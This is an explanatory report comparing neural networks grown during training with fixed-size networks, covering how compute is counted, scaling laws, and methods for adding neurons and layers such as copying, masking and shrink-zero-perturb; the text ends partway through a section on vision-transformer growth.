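# Growing a neural network during training compared with training a fixed one, and whether early capacity matters most

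## What it means to grow a network, and what counts as a fair comparison

Growing a neural network means starting training with a small network and adding parameters as training goes on. Researchers also call this model growth, model expansion or progressive training, and some call it warmstarting when the small network is an existing model. Most developers take the simpler approach of training a network with a fixed architecture, choosing its size before training and keeping it throughout.

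A training step takes less computation on a small network than on a large one, so a run that starts small and grows uses less computation overall, provided that the larger network keeps what the small one learned. But a network with little capacity early in training might end up worse than one that had full capacity from the beginning, even once it grows to the same size. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models. Their results are hard to compare, in good part because studies count computation differently.

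### Sizes, tokens and schedules

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts. Capacity is how much a network can represent. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they normally use the number of parameters instead.

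Networks consist of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of values each layer passes on. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, doubling the depth doubles the parameters in the layers. Doubling the width roughly quadruples them, because most of the weights are in matrices whose dimensions both double. A network a quarter of the size can therefore have a quarter of the layers or half the width. The growth factor, g, is the ratio of the larger network's parameter count to the smaller one's, which is 4 in this case.

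A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the right token. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser changes the parameters slightly in a direction that reduces the loss.

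The learning rate sets how much each update changes the network's weights, and developers vary it according to a schedule. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly from an early peak to almost zero. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. The loss usually drops noticeably while the learning rate falls, so a run stopped before then looks worse than a run of the same length whose schedule was set for that length. To measure how well a large network does on 125 billion tokens, developers therefore have to train it for 125 billion tokens, including the final decay, rather than read the loss off the middle of a longer run.

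Compute also depends on how many of a network's parameters process each token. In a dense network, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) instead contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Its total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those that process a given token. In *EMO*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an MoE with 9.6 billion total and 1.1 billion active parameters, in which the router picks 8 of 128 experts per layer.

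### Where the question came from

Growing a network during training is an older idea than deep learning. Around 1990, Fahlman and Lebiere's *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* described an algorithm that starts with no hidden units, only direct connections from inputs to outputs. It trains those connections until the error stops falling, then adds one hidden unit, permanently freezes that unit's incoming weights, retrains the output connections, and repeats. They thought ordinary training was slow because all the weights change at once, so every unit has to adapt to an environment that keeps changing. Adding and freezing units one at a time removes that problem.

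Fahlman and Lebiere also had to decide how to measure the computation used in training. Their main test was a small but difficult classification problem, 194 points on two interlocking spirals. Cascade-correlation solved it in about 1,700 epochs (passes through the data), against 8,000 for the fastest fixed network reported until then, a roughly fivefold gain. But many of those 1,700 epochs ran on a network much smaller than the final one, so an epoch did not take the same amount of computation in both methods. They therefore counted individual multiply-and-add steps, which they called connection crossings. Cascade-correlation needed 19 million of these, against 438 million for the fixed network, a 23-fold gain. Growth does not account for all of that gain, because cascade-correlation also avoids the backward pass that ordinary training needs.

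The modern version of the question dates from *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), which showed how to turn a trained image classifier into a wider or deeper one that computes exactly or very nearly the same function, and then continue training with nothing frozen. Chen and his colleagues observed that experimenters train many networks in succession, each from scratch, discarding what the previous one learned. They also noted that the best network size changes as training data accumulate, since a small network may be preferable at first and a large one necessary later. In one test, they trained a network with about 30% of the usual parameters in most of its layers, then widened it to the standard size. It reached the same final accuracy as training from scratch, in less time.

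From early on, researchers measured the training of a growing network in two ways. Fahlman and Lebiere counted all the computation the network did from its first step. In the Net2Net workflow, the smaller network already exists, and the experimenter is interested in how long it takes to get the next one ready.

### What a run costs

The standard estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is

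training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the network makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms but is good enough for comparing runs.

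Training a network of 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text at a fixed size takes 6 × 8 billion × 200 billion, or 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If the network instead has 2 billion parameters, a quarter of its full size, for the first half of the tokens and its full size for the second half, the small stage takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the large stage 4.8 × 10²¹. The total is 6.0 × 10²¹, or 62.5% of the compute for the fixed run.

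Suppose further that the grown network ends with a slightly higher loss than the fixed one. That alone doesn't show whether growth helped, because any run with 37.5% less compute would probably end with a somewhat higher loss. The useful comparison is with other ways of using the same 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, two of which are obvious.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
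| Fixed, full budget | 8 billion | 200 billion | 100% | 8 billion |
| Grown | 2 billion, then 8 billion | 100 billion, then 100 billion | 62.5% | 8 billion |
| Fixed, fewer tokens | 8 billion | 125 billion | 62.5% | 8 billion |
| Fixed, smaller | 5 billion | 200 billion | 62.5% | 5 billion |

The run with fewer tokens shows whether the small stage was worth more than the 25 billion full-size tokens that the same compute could have processed. The smaller fixed network is also needed because loss falls with more parameters and with more tokens, with diminishing returns on both, so a given amount of compute has a best division between the two. If 8 billion parameters was too many for this budget, a grown network could beat the shortened run and still lose to a fixed 5-billion-parameter network trained on all the text. We can conclude that growing the network was worthwhile only if it does better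 than both.

In general, if growth happens at a fraction t of the run's tokens, the grown run uses 1 − t(1 − 1/g) of the fixed run's compute, which gives 0.625 again for t = 0.5 and g = 4. However small the small network is, this fraction cannot fall below 1 − t, because the large network still has to train on the remaining tokens. Large savings therefore require late growth, which leaves the new parameters little time to train. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, seems to take this about as far as it can go, growing transformers from no layers or one layer at 80% of the run, for a claimed fivefold reduction in compute at nearly the same loss.

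### Four ways of matching two runs

Comparisons between grown and fixed networks hold different things equal, and papers do not always make clear which.

Matching tokens means that both runs train on the same amount of text. The grown run then uses less compute, so the comparison weighs the compute saved against the increase in loss. This is the natural comparison for a developer limited by data rather than compute, but a small gap in loss at equal tokens does not by itself justify growth. Bu makes the main comparison this way and then adds a shortened fixed run as a check.

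An equal-compute comparison matches total training FLOPs, including those spent while the network is small. It most directly tests whether growing a network uses computation better than training a fixed one, so this report holds the evidence to that standard wherever the sources allow.

Comparing networks at equal GPU-hours comes closest to comparing what developers pay. FLOPs and GPU-hours diverge when hardware sits partly idle, which tends to happen with small networks because their matrix multiplications may be too small to keep a GPU busy. A network a quarter of the size therefore seldom trains four times as fast. But Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, found that their savings in FLOPs carried over to similar savings in time. GPU-hours also depend on the cluster and the software, so a result in hours from one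 laboratory may not hold in another.

The comparison must match final size because size determines how much memory a trained model occupies and how much compute it needs for each answer. In the table above, the 5-billion-parameter network used as much training compute as the grown one, but it would need less compute to run.

A comparison can't meet all these conditions at once for a dense network. Growing the network is meant to reduce the compute used early in training, so a grown and a fixed network with the same final size can't match on both tokens and total FLOPs. A careful study therefore needs more than one fixed run, such as one that matches the grown network's tokens and another that matches its FLOPs.

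Results also look different depending on what the comparison lets vary. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, grew a language model from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters by stacking copies of its layers. At equal compute, the grown model had a loss of 2.151, 2.4% lower than the fixed model's 2.204. For the same pair of runs, they also report a speed-up of 49.1%, because the fixed model needed that much more compute to reach the same loss. Loss curves flatten as training goes on, so a modest difference in loss can correspond to a great many tokens, and reporting only the speed-up makes the gain seem larger than reporting only the loss.

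Researchers also report the gain in compute in two ways, as a speed-up or as a saving. Du and colleagues report a speed-up, which they calculate by dividing the fixed run's FLOPs by the grown run's and subtracting one. In their headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model matched a 300-billion-token run after 194 billion tokens, which is a speed-up of 54.6% but a saving of only 35%. Other researchers report savings, and a saving of 45% would be a speed-up of about 82%.

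### Who pays for the small model

Leaving out the base model, the small network whose weights initialize the larger one, distorts published figures the most.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *bert2BERT*, report saving about 45% of the computation needed to train BERT and 47% for GPT, two early transformer language models, by reusing models of almost half the size. Wang and colleagues report savings of 44.7% for a BERT model and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, also starting from base models half the size. In both papers, the base model already exists, and the savings are on the larger model's training.

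The saving shrinks if the base model does not already exist and has to be trained first. If a half-size base model reads as many tokens as the fixed run, training it takes 50% of that run's compute. With a claimed saving of 45%, training the larger model takes another 55%, for a total of 105%, slightly more than training from scratch. In general, the true saving is the claimed saving minus d/(gD), where d is the number of tokens the base model read, D is the number in the fixed run, and g is the larger model's size divided by the base model's. For GPT2-Medium, with a claimed saving of 22.5% and g = 2, the saving disappears once d reaches 45% of D.

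Bu makes this objection to papers by Wang and colleagues; Chen, Yin and colleagues; Du and colleagues; and Pan and colleagues (2024). Bu says their figures compare the grown model from the moment of growth with a fixed model from its first step. To show the effect, Bu replotted one of the zero-layer experiments this way. When the horizontal axis counts all tokens, the grown network's loss jumps when the new layers are added, then falls until it meets the fixed network's curve. When the axis counts only tokens after growth, the curves no longer meet, because the plot leaves out the training that gave the grown network its head start.

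The objection looks mistaken for one of the four papers. Du and colleagues write in their footnotes that they always add the small model's FLOPs to the large model's. Their base models train on 10 billion tokens at a quarter of the final size, which takes as much compute as 2.5 billion tokens at full size, and they start the grown model's curve at 2.5 billion tokens rather than at zero. Leaving this out of a comparison that runs to 300 billion tokens would have shifted the reported speed-up by only about two percentage points. The dispute is nearly irrelevant when the base stage is short, but counting the compute for a fully trained base model can turn a saving into a loss.

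Bu's own check has a similar gap. To show that the small stage contributed something, Bu trained a second fixed network for 120,000 steps, the number that the grown network spent at full size, and describes the two as having the same compute budget. That leaves out the 480,000 steps of the small stage. The omission hardly matters for the pair with 0.15 billion and 7 billion parameters, where the small stage uses under 2% of the compute of the full fixed run by Bu's formula. In the other pair, the zero-layer network has 39 million parameters and the target has 124 million. There the small stage uses about 25% of the compute of the full fixed run, more than the 20% used after growth, so the reduction in compute is closer to twofold than fivefold.

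Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, deliberately leave out the compute used to train the base model. They treat it as unknown because people who reuse a model often have only the published weights and cannot tell how much compute its training took. This is reasonable for someone in that position, since that compute has already been used whichever way they proceed. But their results, like older ones on reusing models, can only show that a developer who already has a small model should use it to start a larger one. They cannot show that a developer who has nothing yet should begin by training a small model, which is the decision involved in growth during training.

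### Why mixtures of experts need separate accounts

The FLOPs formula for a mixture of experts counts only active parameters, so FLOPs don't show how much the model grew. Jin and colleagues began with 8 experts per layer and doubled the number four times to reach 128, using 8 for every token throughout. Total parameters grew nearly ninefold, while active parameters stayed at 1.1 billion. Under the formula, the grown run therefore used exactly as many FLOPs as a run with 128 experts from the first step.

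The extra experts still take up memory and can slow training. Every expert needs memory for its weights, its gradients (the computed corrections to those weights) and the optimiser's running records, whether or not the current token uses it. Developers usually spread the experts over many GPUs, so each token's data must travel to its experts and back. With more experts, each one also receives fewer tokens from a batch, which splits the work into small matrix multiplications that don't keep the GPUs fully busy. Jin and colleagues measured training steps up to 1.72 times as long with no change in FLOPs.

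A grown mixture of experts can therefore match a fixed one on tokens, FLOPs and final size while using fewer GPU-hours and less memory. A fair comparison would train a fixed network with the full set of experts on fewer tokens, so that both runs take the same number of GPU-hours on the same machines.

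## Why a small network might be enough at the start

Starting small makes sense only if the same compute would achieve less on a large network. The main reason to expect this comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

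L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss at the end of a run as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor of text would have. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however long training lasts. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants, and a and b set how quickly the two terms shrink. The fit gave 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, so doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18%. Researchers have fitted similar laws for mixtures of experts, with the number of experts as a variable.

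Rounder constants make the argument easier to follow, so suppose for illustration that E is 1.7, A is 0.4, B is 1.2 and both exponents are 1/3, with N and D in billions. The size term is then 0.4 for a network of 1 billion parameters and 0.2 for one of 8 billion. The data term is 1.2 after 1 billion tokens, 0.6 after 8 billion and 0.3 after 64 billion.

After 1 billion tokens, the data term is three times as large as the small network's size term. Using the 8-billion-parameter network instead would take eight times the compute and lower the loss by 0.2, while training the small network on eight times as many tokens would take the same compute and lower the loss by 0.6. After 64 billion tokens, another eightfold increase in tokens lowers the loss by only 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 from using the larger network, so the extra parameters are the better use of compute. The table gives the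 loss of each network for the same compute.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss, 1 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.70 (8 billion tokens) | 3.10 (1 billion tokens) |
| 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.40 (64 billion tokens) | 2.50 (8 billion tokens) |
| 3.1 × 10²¹ | 2.25 (512 billion tokens) | 2.20 (64 billion tokens) |
| 2.5 × 10²² | 2.18 (4,096 billion tokens) | 2.05 (512 billion tokens) |

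This argument is only about compute. Under this law, the larger network always has the lower loss for the same number of tokens, so the argument gives a developer who is short of text rather than compute no reason to start small.

The best model size therefore rises with the compute budget. Minimizing L for a fixed compute C = 6ND makes the best N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that exponent in three ways and got 0.46, 0.49 and 0.50, so with 100 times the compute, the best model has roughly ten times the parameters and trains on roughly ten times the tokens. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens with similar compute, on a wide range of tasks.

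If we plot loss against compute for networks of many sizes, the curves cross, and each size has the lowest loss over some range of compute. A fixed network is on the lower boundary of these curves only around the compute budget that suits its size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a network that grows as it trains might stay on this boundary for the whole run.

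### Whether extra parameters do even less early on

In the additive law, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however many tokens the network has trained on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against 404 runs from an earlier study and 134 of their own, and found that extra parameters help more as the number of tokens rises. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

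L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

The additive law is the case k = 1, but their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, the new law cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. With the constants they fitted to the 404 runs, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters would lower the loss by about 0.05 after 1 billion tokens and about 0.10 after 64 billion. The smaller early gain strengthens the case for starting small. But the effect varies with the data, and k was much closer to 1 for models trained on code and for Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements.

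*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compares the loss of networks that differ only in width throughout training. On language and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the loss curves coincided at first, and then the narrower networks fell behind one after another. Early on, extra width barely lowered the loss, even when the networks were compared after the same amount of data. How long the curves stayed together depended on the difficulty of the task. Image classifiers 128 channels wide kept up for a full pass through an easy set of 5 million images, while transformers needed a width of about 4,000 to keep up for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia text.

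Vyas and colleagues saw this agreement when they used a particular rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to the width. In a small test with the standard rule, the curves did not line up, so developers who use that rule may find that narrow and wide networks differ from the beginning.

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, asked why networks with far more units than they needed still generalized well if training stopped early. They found that networks of all sizes learned the parts of a task in a similar order, and that large networks passed through stages similar to those of smaller ones. They concluded that one can stop training a large network when it generalizes about as well as a small one. The same observation is also an argument for growth. If a large network first has to pass through the small network's stages, a small network can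 do that part of the training with less computation. But Caruana and colleagues compared what the networks had learned to do, and networks that behave alike can have quite different weights. Their result therefore doesn't show that a larger network can make good use of a small network's weights, as growth requires.

### Choosing when to change shape

In *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023, published at the ICML conference in 2024), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues used the crossing curves to decide when to change a network during training. They worked mainly with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token.

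One study trained a network in each of its possible shapes, keeping the shape fixed during training, and fitted a curve of error against compute for each. It used these curves to calculate how much compute each shape would need, at every level of error, for the next small improvement. At each level, the network should have the shape that needs the least. This divides the range of errors into intervals, one for each shape, and the network changes shape at the boundaries.

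Their largest reported savings came from changes that add no capacity. An image 120 pixels across gives 4 tokens with 60-pixel patches and 225 with 8-pixel patches, so small patches take far more computation with nearly the same number of parameters. Moving from large patches to small ones during training reached the same accuracy with up to 60% fewer FLOPs than using a fixed patch size. For a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, this schedule halved the compute even compared with the best fixed patch size. For a language model, gradually increasing the context length, which is the number of tokens it processes together, saved up to 40% of the FLOPs.

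Only the experiment on width grew the network by adding parameters. It widened a vision transformer from 192 to 384 and then to 768, increasing it from 5.6 million to 86 million parameters, with random values for the new weights. The error rose briefly after each expansion and then returned to the curve predicted for the larger network. The grown network did at least as well as the fixed ones throughout training. This is encouraging, but these networks were small, and the savings of 60% and 40% do not apply to this experiment.

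Anagnostidis and colleagues did not lower the learning rate at the end of training, and acknowledge that doing so might move the best switching points. They found the largest gains early in training and expected none with unlimited compute. Their method needs fitted curves for every network shape, so a developer without them must first train many fixed networks.

### What has to carry over

The scaling law describes separate runs, each with a fixed network size. Hoffmann and colleagues also matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length. The formula has no value of D for a network that changes size during training.

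To apply the law to growth, we have to assume that only the loss at the moment of growth matters, so that a large network grown from a small one at a loss of 2.4 continues as though it had reached 2.4 by itself. With the illustrative constants, the 1-billion-parameter network reaches 2.4 after 64 billion tokens, which takes as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter network on 8 billion tokens. Trained from scratch, the larger network needs 13.8 billion tokens to reach the same loss. If all the progress carries over, starting small saves the compute of 5.8 billion full-size tokens. If less than about 58% of it carries over, training the large network from the start would have been better. Researchers who reused finished models have measured cases where much of the progress was lost.

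*Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for growing a network. The loss must stay the same when the network grows, and it must then fall as fast, per unit of compute, as that of a fixed large network that has reached the same loss. Developers can guarantee the first condition by the way they add the parameters, but they can check the second only by training the grown network. Shen and colleagues grew networks to the size of GPT2-Large, a language model with 768 million parameters, and the loss curves after growth matched the fixed network's curve. To achieve this, they also had to enlarge the optimiser's state and set the learning rate to the value it would have had in the fixed run at the same loss.

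They then measured how much compute they saved by growing the network. When they doubled the depth twice, the grown network matched a fixed run of 5,000 steps with 30% less compute, one of 10,000 steps with 14.5% less, and one of 14,000 steps with 10.4% less. Each time, the saving equals the compute of 1,450 to 1,500 steps at full size. The argument predicts this, because the gain comes entirely from the early part of training and so is a smaller share of a longer run. Even the 14,000-step run used only about 10 tokens per parameter, half of what Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

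The law also gives an upper limit on what this kind of growth could save in a full-length run. Suppose that a network grows continuously, always has the size at which its loss falls fastest per FLOP, and loses no progress as it grows. Suppose also that L(N, D) describes the loss during a run as well as at the end. Dividing its compute by that of the best fixed network with the same final loss gives

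(1 + 1/s)^(s+1) ÷ (1 + 1/q)^(q+1), where q = 1/b and s = 1/a + 1/b.

The constants A, B and E cancel, and so does Videau and colleagues' k. With both exponents at 1/3, the ratio is 0.93, a saving of 7%. The saving is about 5% with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, and about 9% and 11% with those that Videau and colleagues fitted to their two full sets of runs. The savings are small because the compute needed rises steeply as the loss falls, so a run uses most of its compute near the end, when the network has to be large anyway.

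Growth can save more when the fixed network it is compared with is too large for its token budget. But Du and colleagues trained their fixed 7-billion-parameter model on over 40 tokens per parameter, so this does not explain the 35% saving from growth. Either their fixed network was a weak baseline, or growth helps in some way that the scaling law leaves out.

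## How new parameters are added to a partly trained network

Shen and colleagues' two conditions for growth, an unchanged loss and fast learning afterwards, often conflict. Developers can keep the loss unchanged by choosing new weights that leave every output as it was, a method called function preservation. But the simplest ways to do this also give the new weights little training signal.

### Copying neurons

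Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up, and then applies a simple function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Its outgoing weights determine how much the result adds to the next layer.

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. Its weights form two matrices,

U = [1, 1; 2, −0.5] and W = [2, 4].

Each row of U holds one neuron's incoming weights (a semicolon separates the rows), and W holds the outgoing weights. For the input (1, 2), the neurons have the values 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10.

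Net2Net adds a neuron by copying the incoming weights of an existing one and dividing its outgoing weight equally between the two. Copying the second neuron gives

U = [1, 1; 2, −0.5; 2, −0.5] and W = [2, 2, 2].

The output is still 10 (6 + 2 + 2), and it matches the old output for every other input too. To double the width, developers copy every neuron and halve every outgoing weight.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* that copying neurons this way preserves a transformer's output exactly only when the new width is a whole multiple of the old one. Transformers normalize the values in a layer, often by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, normalization turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and the output is −2. Copying only the second neuron gives (3, 1, 1), which normalizes to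 roughly (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), and the output becomes 0. Copying both neurons avoids the problem because (3, 1, 3, 1) has the same mean and standard deviation as (3, 1).

Yao and colleagues' own method works for any width. They give the new neurons random weights but multiply their values by a mask that starts at zero. They also leave these neurons out of the mean and standard deviation until the mask rises. In most of their experiments, the mask rose steadily to one over 5,000 steps. In a smaller test, raising it over 500 steps or more gave a loss of 3.23 after 10,000 steps, compared with 3.36 when the new neurons took full effect immediately.

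### Adding layers

A transformer layer adds its result to the values it receives, so a layer that computes f turns x into x + f(x). Developers can therefore insert another layer without resizing the existing ones.

The simplest method copies trained layers. A network with layers 1, 2, 3 can become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, called stacking, or 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Both orders change the function the network computes. For example, if a layer adds half of what it receives, it turns 2 into 3, and an identical layer after it turns 3 into 4.5. The loss therefore jumps when the layers are added, then recovers. Bu found almost no difference between the two orders, but copying only the last layer, as in 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, worked worse.

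Developers can preserve the network's function by choosing weights that make f(x) zero in each new layer. Shen and colleagues do this by setting the weights of the layer's normalization steps to zero. Others copy a whole layer but set its last matrix to zero. Shen and colleagues' method doesn't suit BERT because BERT normalizes after adding f(x) to x, so zero normalization weights would erase x as well.

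New layers can also start with random weights, as they would at the beginning of ordinary training. Bu found that the loss jumps much less when the random layers come after the old layers than when they come before them. Wang and colleagues make every weight of the larger network a weighted combination of the small network's weights, and learn the combination in a short training run instead of choosing it by hand.

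### Why an unchanged function can mean slow learning

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. In the example, suppose raising the output by one raises the loss by one. A neuron's outgoing weight then has a gradient equal to the neuron's value, and each incoming weight has a gradient equal to its input multiplied by the outgoing weight.

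For the original second neuron and its copy, the outgoing gradient is 1 and the incoming gradients are 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). After a step with a learning rate of 0.01, both have incoming weights of (1.98, −0.54) and an outgoing weight of 1.99. They are still identical and will remain so after every later step, so the network has three neurons but can only compute what two could. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, call this a symmetry lock. They also show that it persists under Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix's update as a whole to keep a few directions from dominating it, because Muon keeps identical blocks of an update identical.

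When a copied layer is stacked on the original, the two can learn different things because they receive different inputs. Neurons copied within a layer receive the same inputs and can stay identical throughout training. This may be part of the reason plain copying has worked better for adding depth than for adding width.

Setting new weights to zero causes a different problem, because it can slow or prevent learning. If the new neuron has incoming weights of (0.5, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0, its value is 2.5 and the output stays at 10. The outgoing weight has a gradient of 2.5, but the gradients of the incoming weights are the inputs multiplied by the outgoing weight, which is zero. Only the outgoing weight changes in the first step, after which the incoming weights begin to learn, slowly at first. If the incoming weights are also zero, the neuron's value and all its gradients are zero,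 so it never learns. If the weights on both sides are random, they all learn from the first step, but the output is no longer 10.

The conflict depends on which weights are zero. Bu found that new layers made entirely of zeros do not train, and that copied layers with zeros in the normalization weights train poorly. But copies in which only the last matrix was zero learned as fast as ordinary copies and caused no jump in loss. This is probably because only the zeroed weights in a copy have a gradient in the first step, and a matrix has far more weights than a normalization layer.

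Yu and colleagues measured how much the symmetry lock hurts width growth. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 0.5 billion active and 2.5 billion total parameters, and doubled parts of it halfway through training on 200 billion tokens. In one version they only copied neurons. In another they also broke the symmetry by keeping the optimiser's records for the old weights but resetting them to zero for the new ones, and by raising the learning rate of the new weights alone to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps before letting it decay.

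Resetting the records for only one copy works because most optimisers move a weight by a running average of its gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new gradient, then for a gradient of 1, an old weight with an average of 0.5 moves by 0.55 and its reset copy by 0.1, both multiplied by the learning rate. The copies then differ, and so do their later gradients. If both records are reset, or the old record is copied to the new weight, the two copies keep getting the same updates. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, both of these methods led to a clearly higher final loss.

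| What doubled | Fixed from the start | Copied | Copied, symmetry broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner size of each expert | 2.310 | 2.328 | 2.315 |
| Width of the whole network | 2.280 | 2.308 | 2.293 |
| Both | 2.223 | 2.262 | 2.242 |

Breaking the symmetry closed between half and two-thirds of the gap to the fixed network, while the grown runs used 20% to 35% less compute. Even plain copying gained something from the added width, since the network that never grew ended at 2.367, so the copies evidently aren't completely locked together in practice.

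Randomness during training might help copied neurons drift apart. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a language model with 8.5 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One version copied every neuron. Another kept the old network in half of the width and left the other half silent at first. Without any randomness, the version with the silent half had the lower average loss over 128 steps in all three tests, by 0.031 in one and about 0.005 in the others. When Unlu shuffled the data and used dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero at each step, copying did better in all three tests, by up to 0.008. Copying also did better in all six tests that lasted only 16 steps.

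Unlu did not test shuffling and dropout separately. Shuffling can't make two identical neurons differ, since both still see the same data, but dropout can, because it may drop one and keep the other. The differences are tiny and come from very short runs, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show which method a developer should use for a long run.

### Shrinking the old weights

Random new neurons don't stay identical to old ones, as copies can, but they increase the size of the values the next layer receives. Doubling the number of independent terms in a sum typically makes it √2 times as large, so Yu and colleagues multiply all the weights in that sum, old and new, by 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the new terms are exact copies, the sum doubles and the factor is one half, as in Net2Net. Across five combinations of copied, random and zero weights, this rescaling raised the loss more right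 after growth than leaving the weights unchanged did, but led to a lower final loss.

Mallik and colleagues shrink the old weights further and make no attempt to preserve the function. For each weight matrix they compute

new weights = λ × G(old weights) + noise.

G places the old matrix in the corner of a larger one and fills the rest with zeros, λ is 0.4, and the noise is random with a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the width. They call the method shrink-zero-perturb. Treating U from the example as a matrix inside a network that grows from width 2 to width 4 gives, before the noise,

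[0.4, 0.4, 0, 0; 0.8, −0.2, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0].

The noise would have a standard deviation of 0.5 at width 4, enough to nearly obscure the old weights, but only about 0.03 at width 1,024.

The noise makes the new neurons differ from one another and gives them non-zero weights to learn with. Shrinking the old weights keeps the old neurons from dominating, so that the new ones can contribute. Ash and Adams proposed shrinking and adding noise in 2020 for networks that keep training on new data, and Mallik and colleagues took the value of 0.4 from them. They see shrinking as a way to maintain plasticity, since it reduces the large weights that build up during training.

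Mallik and colleagues tested the parts separately on language models similar to GPT-2. Filling the new parameters with zeros worked about as well as copying neurons. Adding noise improved both methods, and shrinking improved them further. Shrink-zero-perturb was the only combination that consistently beat the others at every width. It also consistently beat Net2Net for models of up to 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Its advantage over training from scratch depends on how much the model grows and how long it trains.

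### Whether preserving the function helps

If preservation mattered most, the growth methods with the lowest loss right after growth would also finish with the lowest loss. Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) tested this on BERT in *Landscape-Aware Growing*. They trained a 12-layer model for 500,000 steps, expanded it to 16 layers using 30 different methods, and trained each result for another 100,000 steps. The methods differed in where the new layers went, how they were grouped, and whether they were initialized randomly or copied from existing layers.

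Across the 30 methods, the loss right after growth had a correlation of −0.51 with the final loss, so the methods that disturbed the network least tended to finish worse. The loss 5,000 steps after growth had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss. Picking the method with the lowest loss right after growth led to a final loss of 1.788, while picking after 200 steps found the best method, with a final loss of 1.746. Trying all 30 methods for 200 steps takes 6,000 steps, or 6% of the 100,000 that follow. None of the methods preserved the network's function exactly, although some came close, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an exact method would have done well.

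The best evidence for preservation comes from Yao and colleagues, who grew BERT-Large in six stages. They added the same random weights with and without a mask, which isolates the effect of preservation. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the masked version scored 83.2 and the unmasked one 82.2. On a faster schedule, the scores were 79.1 and 77.9. The fixed network scored 82.2 and took 71 hours to train, while the grown networks took 32 hours on the slower schedule, including the small stages.

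Copying neurons and layers with a version of the bert2BERT method scored 82.1 on the same slower schedule, no better than random weights without a mask. Preservation therefore helped when the new weights could still differ from the old ones. Yao and colleagues attribute masking's advantage over copying partly to exact preservation and partly to the lack of symmetry. The differences of about one point exceed the variation across three runs, but they are in test scores after fine-tuning, and a better score does not always mean a lower training loss.

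Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Automated Progressive Learning for Efficient Training of Vision Transformers*. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet in four stages, increasing its depth and the number of image patches, and tried several ways of initializing the new layers.

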